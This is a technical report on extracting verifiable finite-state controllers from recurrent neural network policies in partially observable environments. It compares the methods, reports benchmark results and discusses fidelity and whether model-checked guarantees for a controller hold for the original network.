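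For a controller with k nodes, the network's memory is a vector of k numbers. In the finished controller this vector is one-hot, meaning that one number is 1 and the others are 0. With three nodes, the possible memories are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The number of possible codes in a QBN with three levels per unit is always a power of three, so a user who wants ten nodes has to allow 27.

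At each step, the network receives the memory vector and the new observation. It computes probabilities for the actions and a score pᵢ for each possible next node. The probability of moving to node i is

softmax(p)ᵢ = exp(pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Such random updates can save memory. A controller that has to wait about 20 steps without useful observations needs about 20 nodes to count them if its updates are deterministic. With random updates, it can stay in one node and leave with probability 0.05 at each step, which also takes 20 steps on average.

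Training a random choice of node is hard because a small change in the scores usually leaves the chosen node unchanged. In the corridor example, the turn at the junction is the only evidence of what the network should have stored when it read the sign, so the correction has to pass back through every memory update in between. Gumbel noise helps because its values g do not depend on the network's parameters. During training, corrections can therefore pass through the smooth function softmax((p + g)/τ), with temperature τ, to all the scores.

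At a moderate temperature τ, the memory might be (0.73, 0.27, 0), which mixes two nodes. The finished controller can never hold such a mixture. The gradient is correct for the mixed memory but not for the final controller's discrete memory, so τ has to fall during training.

The network learns by cloning the original policy, that is, by learning to predict its recorded actions. Its error at each step is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the action that the original policy took. If the original policy turned left in 90 of 100 similar situations, the average error is lowest when the clone turns left with probability 0.9. The clone therefore learns how random the original policy is as well as which action is most likely. Training also drops a random part of the clone's memory signal, which makes the clone less likely to use memory where the current observation is enough.

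Hudák and colleagues extract the controller by querying the trained network on every pair of node n, encoded as a one-hot vector, and observation z. The action probabilities become the controller's action rule for (n, z), and softmax(p) gives the probabilities of the next node. They then delete unreachable nodes.

They also tried training the self-interpretable network with PPO directly, which would have made extraction unnecessary. The discrete memory hampered exploration, and learning was much slower. Koul and colleagues had a similar experience with Atari games, so it seems easier to learn a task with continuous memory and make the memory discrete afterwards.

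### Building a controller directly from the model

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a tool that works from the model without a neural network. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2023), in *Search and Explore*, built it by combining two older methods. One of them, belief exploration, starts from the initial belief and computes the beliefs that can follow each action and observation. The agent always knows its own belief, so the tool can treat beliefs as the states of an ordinary MDP. There may be infinitely many, so it stops at some point and assumes that the agent follows a simple backup controller from there on. If p(s, n) is the backup controller's probability of success from state s and node n, a belief b at the edge of the explored region gets the value

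max over n of Σₛ b(s) · p(s, n).

The backup controller actually achieves this value, so the calculation never promises more than the agent can get.

The other method is the inductive search that Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2022. It searches all controllers with a given number of nodes, checking them in large groups. For each group, it computes how well an agent could do if it could switch between the group's controllers at every step, which no single controller in the group can exceed. If this upper limit is below the value of the best controller found so far, the search discards the group. Otherwise, it splits the group and continues. In one small example, it covered about 20 billion controllers with 545 model-checking runs.

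SAYNT alternates between belief exploration and controller search. The search supplies better backup controllers for belief exploration, which in turn shows which actions are worth trying for each observation. In the same example, this information cut the model-checking runs needed to find the best controller from 105 to 23. In another problem, where the aim was to reach a target in as few steps as possible, the controller from belief exploration alone took 18,870 steps on average, the one from search alone took 8,223, and the one from SAYNT took 4,805, which is optimal.

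### Results on single models

The seven test problems have between 4,800 and 520,000 states. SAYNT had 30 minutes for each problem, and Lexpop took about as long, including two to eight minutes for extraction after training. Hudák and colleagues ran SAYNT once, because it is deterministic, and Lexpop ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. The values are probabilities of success for the last three problems and expected rewards for the others, with costs as negative numbers. Higher values are better.

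| Problem | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | ALERGIA controller | Self-interpretable controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
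| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The network's values are estimates from simulation, usually from more than 2,000 runs, whereas the controllers' values are exact for the model. An estimated success probability of 0.61 from 2,000 independent runs has a standard error of about 0.01. The simulations also counted any run unfinished after 600 steps as a failure, while Storm computes the probability of reaching the target at any time. The difference of 0.01 in evade-n17 is therefore too small to support a conclusion. The difference of 0.03 in drone-2-8-1 is more likely to be real, because it is an average over several training runs.

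On the five largest problems, both kinds of extracted controller beat SAYNT in all ten runs. Hudák and colleagues' statistical test gives a p-value of 0.00098 in each case, which is 1/2¹⁰, the probability of winning all ten runs if each were a fair coin flip. According to their analysis, SAYNT mostly could not improve on its initial memoryless controller for large models in the time available, because the controllers it considered were too large and there were too many beliefs to explore.

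SAYNT won all ten comparisons on rocks-16, mainly because the network was already about 11 points behind before extraction. The self-interpretable controller lost only another half point. In maze-10, the network did better than SAYNT in simulation, but extraction removed that lead.

In network-5-10-8, the self-interpretable controllers did better with only three nodes than ALERGIA's did with an average of 11. A controller with few nodes can still be hard to read, because much of the policy is stored in its action rule rather than its memory. In evade-n17, this rule can have hundreds of thousands of entries, one for each combination of node and observation, and each entry gives probabilities for up to seven actions.

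A controller's exact value also does not show how much better another policy could do. In intercept-16, the controller succeeds with probability 0.99, which leaves almost no room for improvement. In drone-2-8-1, it succeeds 58 per cent of the time, and the best possible policy might do only slightly better or much better. Lexpop provides no upper bound on what that policy could achieve.

### One controller for many environments

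Engineers often do not know exactly which environment an agent will face. A hidden-model POMDP describes this situation as a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities or rewards. As AIhub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) explains, a controller for one of these models can run in all the others, but the agent does not know which one it is in. The robust value of a controller π is its value in the worst model:

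J(π) = minᵢ Vᵢ(π).

Suppose there are two versions of the corridor, one where the sign is correct and one where it always points the wrong way. A controller that follows the sign succeeds with probability 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, so its robust value is 0. A controller that ignores the sign and always turns left has a robust value of 1/2, because left is correct half the time in both versions.

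*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) introduced rfPG, an algorithm that finds robust controllers directly. It represents the controller by adjustable probabilities for its actions and memory updates. In each round, it finds the model in which the current controller does worst, computes how a small change in each probability would affect the controller's value there, and adjusts the probabilities to improve that value. In a small example with an unknown wind, it found a two-node controller that uses its memory to identify which version of the environment it is in.

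The robust version of Lexpop also looks for the worst case, but uses it to train the network:

1. PPO trains the network on a small collection of models from the set.
2. ALERGIA or the self-interpretable network extracts a controller.
3. The search tool PAYNT finds the model in which this controller does worst.
4. That model joins the collection, and training continues.

The newest model receives about 60 per cent of the 256 simulators, the one before it 24 per cent, the next about 10 per cent, and so on. The network is therefore trained mostly on its latest weakness, but also on earlier ones.

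Hudák and colleagues gave both methods one hour and ran each ten times. The table shows the interquartile means of the robust values, where higher is better.

| Problem | States per model | Models | rfPG | Lexpop, ALERGIA | Lexpop, self-interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
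| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

The size of each model matters more here than the number of models. rfPG won on the two problems with the smallest models, even though these problems have 6,000 and 12,000 models. It fell behind as the models grew, because each update involves a calculation over the whole state space. On avoid, the typical Lexpop run was better, but rfPG produced the best controller.

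The two largest differences, in drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles, need some caution. With several memory nodes, rfPG could not finish its first update on these problems within the hour, so Hudák and colleagues reduced its controllers to one node, which meant Lexpop was compared with memoryless controllers. The results show that rfPG does not scale to models of this size, but not how good its controllers would be with more time and more memory nodes.

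When Hudák and colleagues added random models to the training collection for drone-2-6-1, rather than the worst one, training became unstable. The network's results on its training models were also far better than the controller's robust value on the whole set, whichever extraction method was used.

Even with worst-case selection, the network and the controller differed more than in the tests on single models. The network's memory had to help identify the environment as well as the state. In moving_obstacles, ALERGIA gave unstable results. The self-interpretable network did better there, partly because it continued training from one round to the next, while ALERGIA started from scratch each time.

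In avoid-large, the gap widened as the network improved. To investigate, Hudák and colleagues trained another clone without the layers that reduce its memory to a choice of nodes. This clone passed its continuous hidden state directly to the next step and matched the original network's performance on the training models. Cloning had therefore worked, and they attribute the gap to this problem's memory limit of ten nodes. The experiment does not show how many nodes would have been enough.

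Galesloot and colleagues had seen a similar pattern using a QBN in their 2024 preprint. As their network became better at its task, the QBN became worse at reconstructing the network's hidden states. They suggest that the network uses more of the hidden-state space as it learns, which makes the states harder to group. If this holds more widely, results from extracting a controller early in training could overstate how well extraction will work on the final network.

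### When the set of models is infinite

When probabilities are known only to lie within an interval, there are infinitely many possible models. *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) presents the final version of a method for this case. Like robust Lexpop, the method alternates between extracting a controller and searching for a bad model, but it does not use reinforcement learning.

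Each round starts with one POMDP whose probabilities lie within the intervals. The method simulates 256 runs of up to 200 steps, tracks the belief in each run, and chooses the best action for that belief according to QMDP or a slightly tighter approximation. A GRU network with 16 units learns to choose the same actions from the observations alone. The method then uses k-means clustering to extract a controller with at most nine nodes.

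The controller and the intervals together form a Markov chain with uncertain probabilities. Let V(s, n) be the worst-case expected cost from state s and node n, and C(s, n) the expected cost of the next action. Then

V(s, n) = C(s, n) + max over P of Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · V(s′, n′),

where P ranges over all transition probabilities that the intervals allow. Solving these equations gives an upper bound on the controller's expected cost in every allowed model.

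The bound can be too pessimistic, because the equations allow the environment's probabilities to differ between memory nodes. Suppose an action leads to X with probability p, which lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise to Y. With node 1 in memory, X costs 10 and Y costs nothing. With node 2, X costs nothing and Y costs 10. The worst case for node 1 is p = 0.8, with an expected cost of 8, and the worst case for node 2 is p = 0.6, with an expected cost of 4. If both nodes are equally likely, the average is 6. But in a real environment p has a single value that does not depend on the agent's memory, so the average cost is 5 whatever p is. The guarantee is still valid, since the true cost never exceeds the bound.

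For the next round of training, Galesloot and colleagues need an actual POMDP with a single probability for each transition. They find one with a linear program that maximizes

Σ T(s′ | s, a) · ψ(a, n′ | s, n) · V(s′, n′)

over all T within the intervals. Here, ψ(a, n′ | s, n) is the probability that the controller takes action a and moves to node n′, and the sum covers all states, actions and nodes. The result is a heuristic choice, not necessarily the worst model. For instance, the program gives every node the same weight, however rarely the controller uses it.

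Galesloot and colleagues compared their method with sequential convex programming, which optimizes a controller of fixed size by solving a series of simpler problems. The table gives worst-case expected costs, so lower is better. The lower bound is the cost for an agent that sees the full state. The extracted controllers had at most nine nodes. The last two columns summarize 20 runs.

| Problem | Lower bound | Convex programming, 3 nodes | Convex programming, 9 nodes | Extracted, median | Extracted, best |
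|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.24 | 116.03 | 116.58 | 103.91 | 102.10 |
| Avoid | 18.05 | 20.07 | 29.51 | 18.29 | 18.20 |
| Evade | 31.19 | 37.97 | 39.78 | 37.95 | 37.10 |
| Intercept | 16.99 | 31.57 | 101.12 | 47.82 | 31.61 |

The extracted controllers were clearly better on Aircraft and Avoid, about equal on Evade, and worse on Intercept when convex programming used three nodes. Intercept is the problem that requires gathering information, and results there varied a lot, with an interquartile range of 27. The published median for Aircraft is slightly higher than the 103.3 in the preprint.

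Learning the memory structure made the method much less sensitive to the chosen controller size. With 16 nodes on Aircraft, the cost of the convex-programming controller rose to 157.20, while the median for the extracted controllers was 103.28. More nodes give convex programming more variables to optimize, and Galesloot and colleagues suspect that it gets stuck in poor solutions. But the extracted controllers took longer to find. In the preprint, a run on Aircraft averaged almost three hours, mostly spent computing worst-case costs, compared with 19 minutes for convex programming with three nodes.

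The preprint compares networks trained on worst-case models with networks trained only on the model in the middle of the intervals, using a QBN in both cases. Training on worst-case models reduced the median cost on Intercept from 110.47 to 79.71, but slightly increased it on Evade, from 36.64 to 37.96.

There is also no proof that the alternation converges, and Galesloot and colleagues describe this as an open problem. A controller that handles the latest bad model well may do worse on an earlier one, so they keep the best controller from all 50 rounds. Its worst-case bound is valid whether or not the alternation has converged.

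### Known models and missing comparisons

PPO can learn from simulated runs alone, but Lexpop still needs a complete model of the environment. Its simulator and Storm, which evaluates the controller, both get the transition probabilities from that model. The large gains over SAYNT therefore apply to planning in a known environment, and do not show that one can train an agent in an unknown environment and then verify it.

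Lexpop's experiments cover the probability of reaching a target and the total reward collected on the way. They do not include full LTL specifications, such as visiting two places infinitely often. One could in principle add an automaton to the model, as Carr and colleagues did, but this would enlarge the state space and give the network more to track.

The method also takes some manual work, which the time limits do not include. For several sets of models, Hudák and colleagues had to design the training reward by hand. They found that an agent may do nothing if the reward for reaching the goal is too small, and may ignore important parts of the task if it is too large. They chose 400 points for avoid and 160 for rover, and also adjusted the number of training rounds to the problem.

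Hudák and colleagues could not get Carr and colleagues' method to run, so no experiment compares the two methods on the same problems. The published sizes and times allow only a rough comparison. Carr and colleagues' largest solved grid had at least 810,000 states, more than any model in Lexpop's tests, but solving it took about 17 hours. Lexpop trained a network and extracted a controller for a model with 520,000 states in about half an hour, but the hardware and the task were different.

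## How is fidelity measured, and where do extracted controllers go wrong?

Fidelity is how closely an extracted controller reproduces the behaviour of its network. Researchers measure it in at least four ways, and a controller can score perfectly on one and poorly on another. The verification papers mostly report only the controller's value, which reveals little about whether it acts like the network. Errors arise mainly when extraction merges histories that the network treats differently, or when it extrapolates the network's behaviour to situations missing from the recordings.

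### Four measures

Reconstruction error compares memory vectors. For a QBN b_h and T recorded hidden states, it is

R = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖hₜ − b_h(hₜ)‖²,

the average squared distance between a hidden state and its reconstruction. A small distance can still matter a great deal. In the corridor example, suppose the hidden state is (0.80, 0.01) after a left sign and (0.80, −0.01) after a right sign. A QBN that rebuilds both as (0.80, 0) has an error of only 0.0001, but the agent can then only guess at the junction. Conversely, if one large component counts corridor cells and never affects the actions, a QBN can lose the count, and so have a large error, without changing a single decision.

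Action agreement compares decisions. Give both policies the same history, and let h be the network's hidden state, n the controller's node and z the latest observation. Their disagreement is

d = ½ · Σₐ |g(a | h) − γ(a | n, z)|,

which is 0 if the action probabilities are equal and 1 if the policies have no action in common. One can average over the histories in the network's own runs or over those in the controller's runs:

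A_net = average of 1 − d over the network's histories,

A_con = average of 1 − d over the controller's histories.

A_net and A_con can differ widely. Suppose a network always drives straight ahead in the middle lane, so the recordings contain no driving in the left lane. The extracted controller does the same, except that at each step it moves left with probability 0.01, and once in the left lane it stays there. A_net is 0.99. In runs of 200 steps, however, the controller spends an average of 113 steps in the left lane, where the network would always steer back to the middle, so A_con is only 0.43.

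If the controller agreed with the network on every history the network can produce, the two would produce the same histories. They can differ when agreement is slightly below 1, or when the test runs miss some histories.

The fourth measure is the difference in value,

ΔV = V(controller) − V(network).

A controller can agree with the network on most decisions and still differ greatly from it in value, because most decisions may be easy. A run through the corridor takes 23 decisions on average, and 22 of them are to walk forward. A controller that always turns left differs from a perfect network at half the junctions, so it agrees on about 98 per cent of all decisions, but its probability of success is 1/2 instead of 1.

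Policies with equal values don't necessarily choose the same actions either. Always turning left and always turning right both succeed with probability 1/2, but they never agree at the junction. If the specification were instead to avoid a hazard in the left branch, the left-turning policy would violate it in every run and the right-turning policy in none.

### What the studies report

Hudák and colleagues explicitly ask about the fidelity of their controllers, but they answer by comparing values. They obtain their networks' values by simulation, so readers can at least estimate ΔV.

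The verification papers by Carr, Jansen and Topcu report less about fidelity. The results in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* and in the 2021 article by Carr and colleagues include the controller's value, but not an agreement score or the network's own value. The 2021 article does report an accuracy of 84 to 90 per cent, but this measures how well the network fits its training data. A controller that succeeds with probability 0.92 might therefore imitate a network that succeeds with probability 0.99 or 0.80.

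This also makes weak results hard to explain. Carr and colleagues use entropy to judge whether the extraction or the network is at fault. They could have tested this more directly by replaying the controller's histories on the network and comparing the actions.

Some studies from 2025 and 2026 measure fidelity by comparing behaviour directly. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) extract automata from networks that accept or reject sequences, including sequences of real numbers. They then compare the outputs of network and automaton on test sequences. In a type I error, the automaton accepts a sequence that the network rejects, because the automaton groups inputs or states too coarsely. In a type II error, the automaton rejects a sequence that the network accepts, because too few runs were recorded.

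Fidelity was 100 per cent on all seven Tomita languages. For the sixth, the network was only 99.89 per cent accurate, but the automaton had exactly the three states that the language requires. If the automaton implements the rule correctly, it must disagree with the network on every string the network misclassifies. The fidelity test probably contained none of those strings.

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, use a stricter standard, which requires every action in a run to match the expert's. Their small recurrent networks learn arithmetic by imitating an expert program that reads, writes and moves on an unlimited grid. After training on numbers of at most three digits, some of the networks matched the expert at all 50,070,010 steps of adding two numbers of 5,000 nines each. The tests include numbers that repeat a single digit, because random numbers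 can miss important failures. An earlier network, the Neural GPU, had done well on long random binary numbers but failed on some with long carries.

Even exhaustive testing up to a fixed length can miss errors on longer inputs. Papazov and colleagues constructed controllers for binary addition and multiplication that match the expert on every input of training length but stop too early on longer ones. These controllers have 14 and 38 states, only a few more than the experts' 11 and 32. The paper also proves that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and compute a test length sufficient to establish that they always agree.

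That proof relies on the unlimited grid. In a finite POMDP, one can compare two deterministic finite-state controllers completely by searching every reachable combination of an environment state and a node from each controller. A recurrent network has no small set of nodes to search, so researchers usually compare a controller with its network by sampling.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, measure whether a policy's memory contains what it needs. They train networks whose only memory is a discrete code to imitate an expert. Let C be the code, O the current observation, and Γ the class of histories that the policy must keep apart from others. Their score is

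S = 1 − H(Γ | C, O) / H(Γ | O),

where H is the uncertainty in bits that remains about Γ. In the corridor, Γ is the side shown on the sign, so H(Γ | O) is 1 bit. If the code holds the wrong side 2 per cent of the time, 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain and S is 0.86. That would fail Li and colleagues' test, which requires more than 0.9, although 98 per cent of runs would succeed.

This score is computed on the expert's histories, and the policy's success rate in its own runs is reported separately. In the hardest task with camera images, an extra training signal raised the number of networks that passed the memory test from zero to six out of eight. The success rate rose from 0.08 to 0.57, so good memory on the expert's histories did not ensure success in the policy's own runs.

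### From rounding to too few nodes

The first errors come from rounding, which discards the differences between vectors that share a code. The lower scores in Breakout, for example, came from poor reconstruction of rare situations. Rounding observations has similar effects. Slimi and colleagues group real-valued inputs into intervals and look for recorded sequences that fall into the same intervals but produce different outputs. If they find any, the intervals are too wide.

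The controller can also go wrong when it updates its memory. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that two histories that produce exactly the same hidden vector will also produce the same vector after any further input, but this isn't true of vectors that merely share a code. Suppose the hidden states after a left and a right sign differ slightly but both have the code M throughout the corridor. At the junction, the difference grows and the codes become L and R. In the recordings, M leads to L and R equally often. A deterministic controller has to choose one, and a stochastic controller chooses at random. Both succeed with probability 1/2, because M doesn't record which sign appeared.

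Such conflicts can occur in Carr and colleagues' version of QBN insertion, but not in Koul and colleagues'. Carr and colleagues suggest that extra nodes could represent them. When the continuous memory remains in place, a code can miss much of the information the network uses. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, a robot sees which of two sides to grasp and which of two slots to use, then has to wait. It needs two bits of memory, but a code read from a GRU's hidden state contained only 1.06 bits. The network carried the rest in its continuous memory.

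Papazov and colleagues use such conflicts to choose how finely to divide the hidden states. They group hidden states linked by distances of at most ε. If a group has several successors for the same input, they try to merge those successors. If merging them leads to a contradiction, they halve ε and start again. In the corridor, L and R cannot merge because they require different turns, so ε would shrink until the two signs have separate nodes. The finished controller reproduces all the recorded runs.

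An extracted controller may lack entries for combinations of node and observation that never occurred in the sampled runs. Papazov and colleagues leave these entries undefined, and in one example their extracted machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs. Environments with many observations are much harder to cover. In Hudák and colleagues' evade-n17 problem, a million recorded steps would cover each of a three-node controller's 474,000 combinations only about twice, even if all of them were possible and equally common. The remaining entries have to be extrapolated, and these guesses affect the computed value because a model checker includes every entry that the controller can reach.

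Errors also come from averaging choices that the network makes after different histories. Suppose an agent has to take two steps in the same direction to get around an obstacle. Depending on the history, the network goes left twice or right twice, each half the time. A one-node controller fitted to these actions goes left with probability 1/2 at each step. It matches the overall frequency of each action exactly but takes two steps in the same direction only half the time.

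The controller's entropy is then the maximum for two actions, although the network's own action probabilities were never close to even. The same can happen when a QBN reconstructs two different hidden states as a point halfway between them. Under Carr and colleagues' rule, the response would be to collect more training data, but the controller needs another node.

Papazov and colleagues reduce this problem in networks that represent their memory updates as probabilities. They continue training with the penalty 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², which is 0.5 for two equally likely choices and 0 when one choice is certain. By the end of training, the second most likely choice has a probability of around 10⁻⁷, so keeping only the most likely choice changes very little.

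Finally, a controller may have too few nodes. In Li and colleagues' robot task, each decision has only two options, but the robot has to remember four combinations of side and slot. A controller with three nodes must treat two of these combinations as the same. If it merges the two slots on the left side, it has to guess the slot in half the runs, so it succeeds in at most 75 per cent of all runs. To check whether a controller fails because of too few nodes or poor training, one can train the same imitator with continuous memory, as Hudák and colleagues did for avoid-large.

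Training can fail even when a task requires little memory. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, the number of bits to remember stays the same however long the delay is, but longer delays made learning less reliable. With two or three bits and a delay of 100 steps, none of 32 runs passed.

### How minimization fills in the gaps

Minimization can hide missing entries. Suppose a machine has three nodes, A, B and C, each reached after different observations. The table shows all the recorded transitions, and a run ends when the agent turns or stops.

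| Node | Clear road | Fork | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | forward, stay in A | turn left | – |
| B | forward, stay in B | – | stop |
| C | forward, stay in C | turn right | – |

Nodes A and B can merge because none of their recorded actions conflict, and so can B and C. But A and C cannot merge, because they turn in different directions at a fork. It would therefore be a mistake to merge all three nodes because A matches B and B matches C. Li and colleagues warn about this pattern, in which compatibility is not transitive.

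There are therefore two smallest machines, each with two nodes. If B merges with A, the agent turns left when it reaches a fork in B, and if B merges with C, it turns right. Both machines reproduce every recorded run, but at most one does what the network would do at that fork.

Suppose the agent reaches a fork in B with probability 0.02, must turn right there to succeed, and succeeds in all other runs. The machine that turns right succeeds with probability 1 and the other with probability 0.98, so only the first satisfies P≥0.99 (◇ goal). About 13 per cent of the time, 100 recorded runs would include no such fork. The original table shows that the entry is missing, but after minimization it looks like any other entry.

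### What minimized machines concealed in Atari

Danesh and colleagues found that minimized machines were also misleading as explanations. In Pong, one state combined frames that looked quite different to a person. In Boxing, one state had branches for frames in which the agent lands a punch, takes a punch or stands away from its opponent.

They therefore started from the unminimized machine and simplified only its diagram. They replaced unbranched sequences of states with single arrows, unrolled loops that the policy went through only once per visit, and combined parallel arrows between the same two states. They also condensed the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The remaining states are mainly decision points, where different observations lead to different next states.

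To see what drives a decision, they compared two observations, o₁ and o₂, that lead to different branches. For each feature f of the observation code that differs between them, they assigned every pixel i a share Sᵢ of the difference, so that

Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂).

In Pong, a single decision point remained, where the policy chose one of three loops at the start of each round. The choice depended on the ball's starting position, which differs slightly between odd and even rounds. The two images compared were almost identical, and the method highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. This might wrongly suggest that the agent was planning its shot.

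Danesh and colleagues then tested whether such choices mattered. At each decision point, they started with the least used branch, redirected the machine from it to the most used branch, and ran the machine again. They removed the branch permanently if the score fell by no more than a set tolerance. This functional pruning can change the machine's actions. In Pong, it left a single loop and the score stayed at 21, so the original and pruned machines had equal value but behaved differently.

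The experiments covered seven deterministic Atari games and three stochastic control tasks, with two bottleneck sizes for each. The table gives the results for the smaller size, and higher scores are better.

| Environment | States | Decision points | Score | Decision points after pruning | Score after pruning | States after minimization | Decision points after minimization | Score after minimization |
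|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 5 | 5 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 19 | 19 | 100 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 404 | 0 | 404 | 8 | 8 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 3,060 | 0 | 3,060 | 21 | 21 | 3,060 |
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 2,580 | 0 | 2,580 | 16 | 16 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 1,820 | 0 | 1,820 | 30 | 30 | 1,820 |
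| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | −77.1 | 2 | −80.7 | 3 | 3 | −80 |
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 500 | 2 | 500 | 3 | 2 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 180.4 | 184 | 172.2 | 41 | 41 | 165 |

Boxing shows most clearly how minimization can distort a machine's structure. The extracted machine was a sequence of 1,274 states that never branched. The minimized machine had 19 states, and in every one the next state depended on the observation. A reader who saw only the minimized machine would conclude that the policy constantly reacts to the screen.

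Minimization lowered the score in Acrobot and Lunar Lander but not in any of the Atari games. With the larger bottlenecks, the score fell from −77.1 to −86 in Acrobot and from 204.9 to 147 in Lunar Lander. Arbitrary entries for unrecorded transitions would produce this pattern, because the machine can reach those transitions only through randomness, but Danesh and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their table compares machines only with each other, so it does not show how much the bottlenecks had already changed the behaviour.

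The pruned machines for the two simplest control tasks were easy to understand. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the machine mostly alternated between pushing left and right, depending on the pole's velocity and angle. In Acrobot, the machine swung a two-part arm upwards by reversing its push whenever the arm could rise no further. The Lunar Lander machine kept 184 of its 195 decision points, which indicates that its policy depended on observations.

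The Atari result also held for a second training algorithm. Danesh and colleagues repeated the analysis with R2D2, which scored higher than the first algorithm in four of the seven games (in Space Invaders, about 51,000 points compared with 1,820). Pruning again removed every decision point without lowering the scores.

When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, the method often produced machines too complex to analyse. Episodes shared some states, but most states occurred in only one episode. The researchers suggest that the quantization or the reductions may be inadequate, or that the network itself may have stored many separate action patterns and may follow whichever one best matches the current observations.

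## Does a guarantee for the controller hold for the original network?

A guarantee for the extracted controller does not automatically hold for the original network, which may violate a requirement that a model checker has proved for the controller. A weaker guarantee holds for the network if one can bound how often the two would choose different actions, but for a recurrent network one usually has to estimate this frequency from sampled runs. Deploying the controller instead of the network avoids the problem, but the controller usually performs somewhat worse.

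### Three policies, one guarantee

Extraction with a QBN involves three policies. The original network carries its full hidden state from one step to the next. The quantized network passes its hidden state through the QBN at every step, and fine-tuning may also have changed its weights. The controller is a table of nodes, actions and transitions. The model checker receives only the POMDP and this table, so its answer does not depend on how the table was produced.

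The guarantee also covers the quantized network if the controller behaves identically to it. This requires the current code and observation to completely determine the next code, as they do in Koul and colleagues' version. The table must also have a correct entry for every combination of code and observation that can occur, and the controller must use the quantized network's action probabilities.

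A guarantee for the quantized network doesn't automatically hold for the original. Koul and colleagues compare the inserted QBNs to wires that add some noise, and note that the resulting network may not behave identically to the original. Fine-tuning brings the two closer on the recorded runs but doesn't prove that they agree anywhere else.

Carr and colleagues call the extracted controller only a prediction and correctly conclude that its guarantees "do not directly carry over to the RNN-based policy". They overstate the result later in the article, when they describe their main aim as "provable guarantees on RNN-based policies", and in the title, which calls these policies verifiable.

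### A network that forgets the sign

In the corridor example, suppose the network's memory is a single number h, which works as follows:

- At the sign, h becomes 1 for "left" and −1 for "right".
- In each corridor cell, h falls by 0.01.
- At the junction, the network turns left if h is at least 0, and right otherwise.

A drift like this could easily survive training, because the average run crosses only 20 cells. After a right sign, h is already negative and keeps falling, so the network always turns the right way. After a left sign and k cells, h is 1 − 0.01k, which drops below 0 at the 101st cell. If the corridor is that long, the network turns right and fails. Its probability of success is

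1 − ½ · 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9970.

Inserting a quantizer that rounds h to 1 or −1, whichever is nearer, before every update stops the drift from building up. After a left sign, h falls from 1 to 0.99 in the first cell. The quantizer rounds it back to 1, so it falls to 0.99 again in the next cell, and the same happens in each cell after that. Only two codes remain, and the resulting table is the two-node controller from the beginning of the report, which succeeds with probability 1.

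A model checker therefore correctly verifies P≥0.999 (◇ goal) for the controller, but the original network does not satisfy this requirement.

Here the rounding repaired a fault, but it can also introduce one, as it did in Breakout. A controller may therefore violate a requirement that its network meets.

The drifting network has an exact finite equivalent, but it is much larger. A controller with 102 nodes can reproduce all the network's decisions, using 101 nodes for the values from 1 down to 0 and one for all negative values. A model checker would give this controller a success probability of 0.9970.

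### What tests and tables would reveal

Testing the network might not expose the fault. Hudák and colleagues evaluate their networks on at least 512 finished runs. The drifting network fails in about 0.3 per cent of runs, so the probability that 512 runs include no failure is

(1 − 0.00296)⁵¹² ≈ 0.22.

A single failure in 512 runs would not be conclusive either, because a network that just meets the requirement, with a failure probability of exactly 0.001, would still fail at least once with probability 0.40. Telling the two networks apart takes more runs. In 5,000 runs, one would expect about 15 failures from the drifting network and five from the acceptable one.

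The transition table can also provide a warning if it records the original network's memory. Suppose we label each value of h as 1 or −1, whichever is nearer, but leave the network's memory unrounded. From code 1, the observation "corridor" then almost always leads back to code 1, but at the 101st cell it leads to code −1. The table therefore contains two conflicting transitions, one about 3,400 times as common as the other. A million recorded steps would include about 130 instances of the rarer one.

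A controller with a deterministic memory update can keep only one of the two transitions. If it keeps the common one, it succeeds with probability 1. If it keeps the rare one, it switches to the wrong node in the first cell after every left sign and succeeds with probability 1/2.

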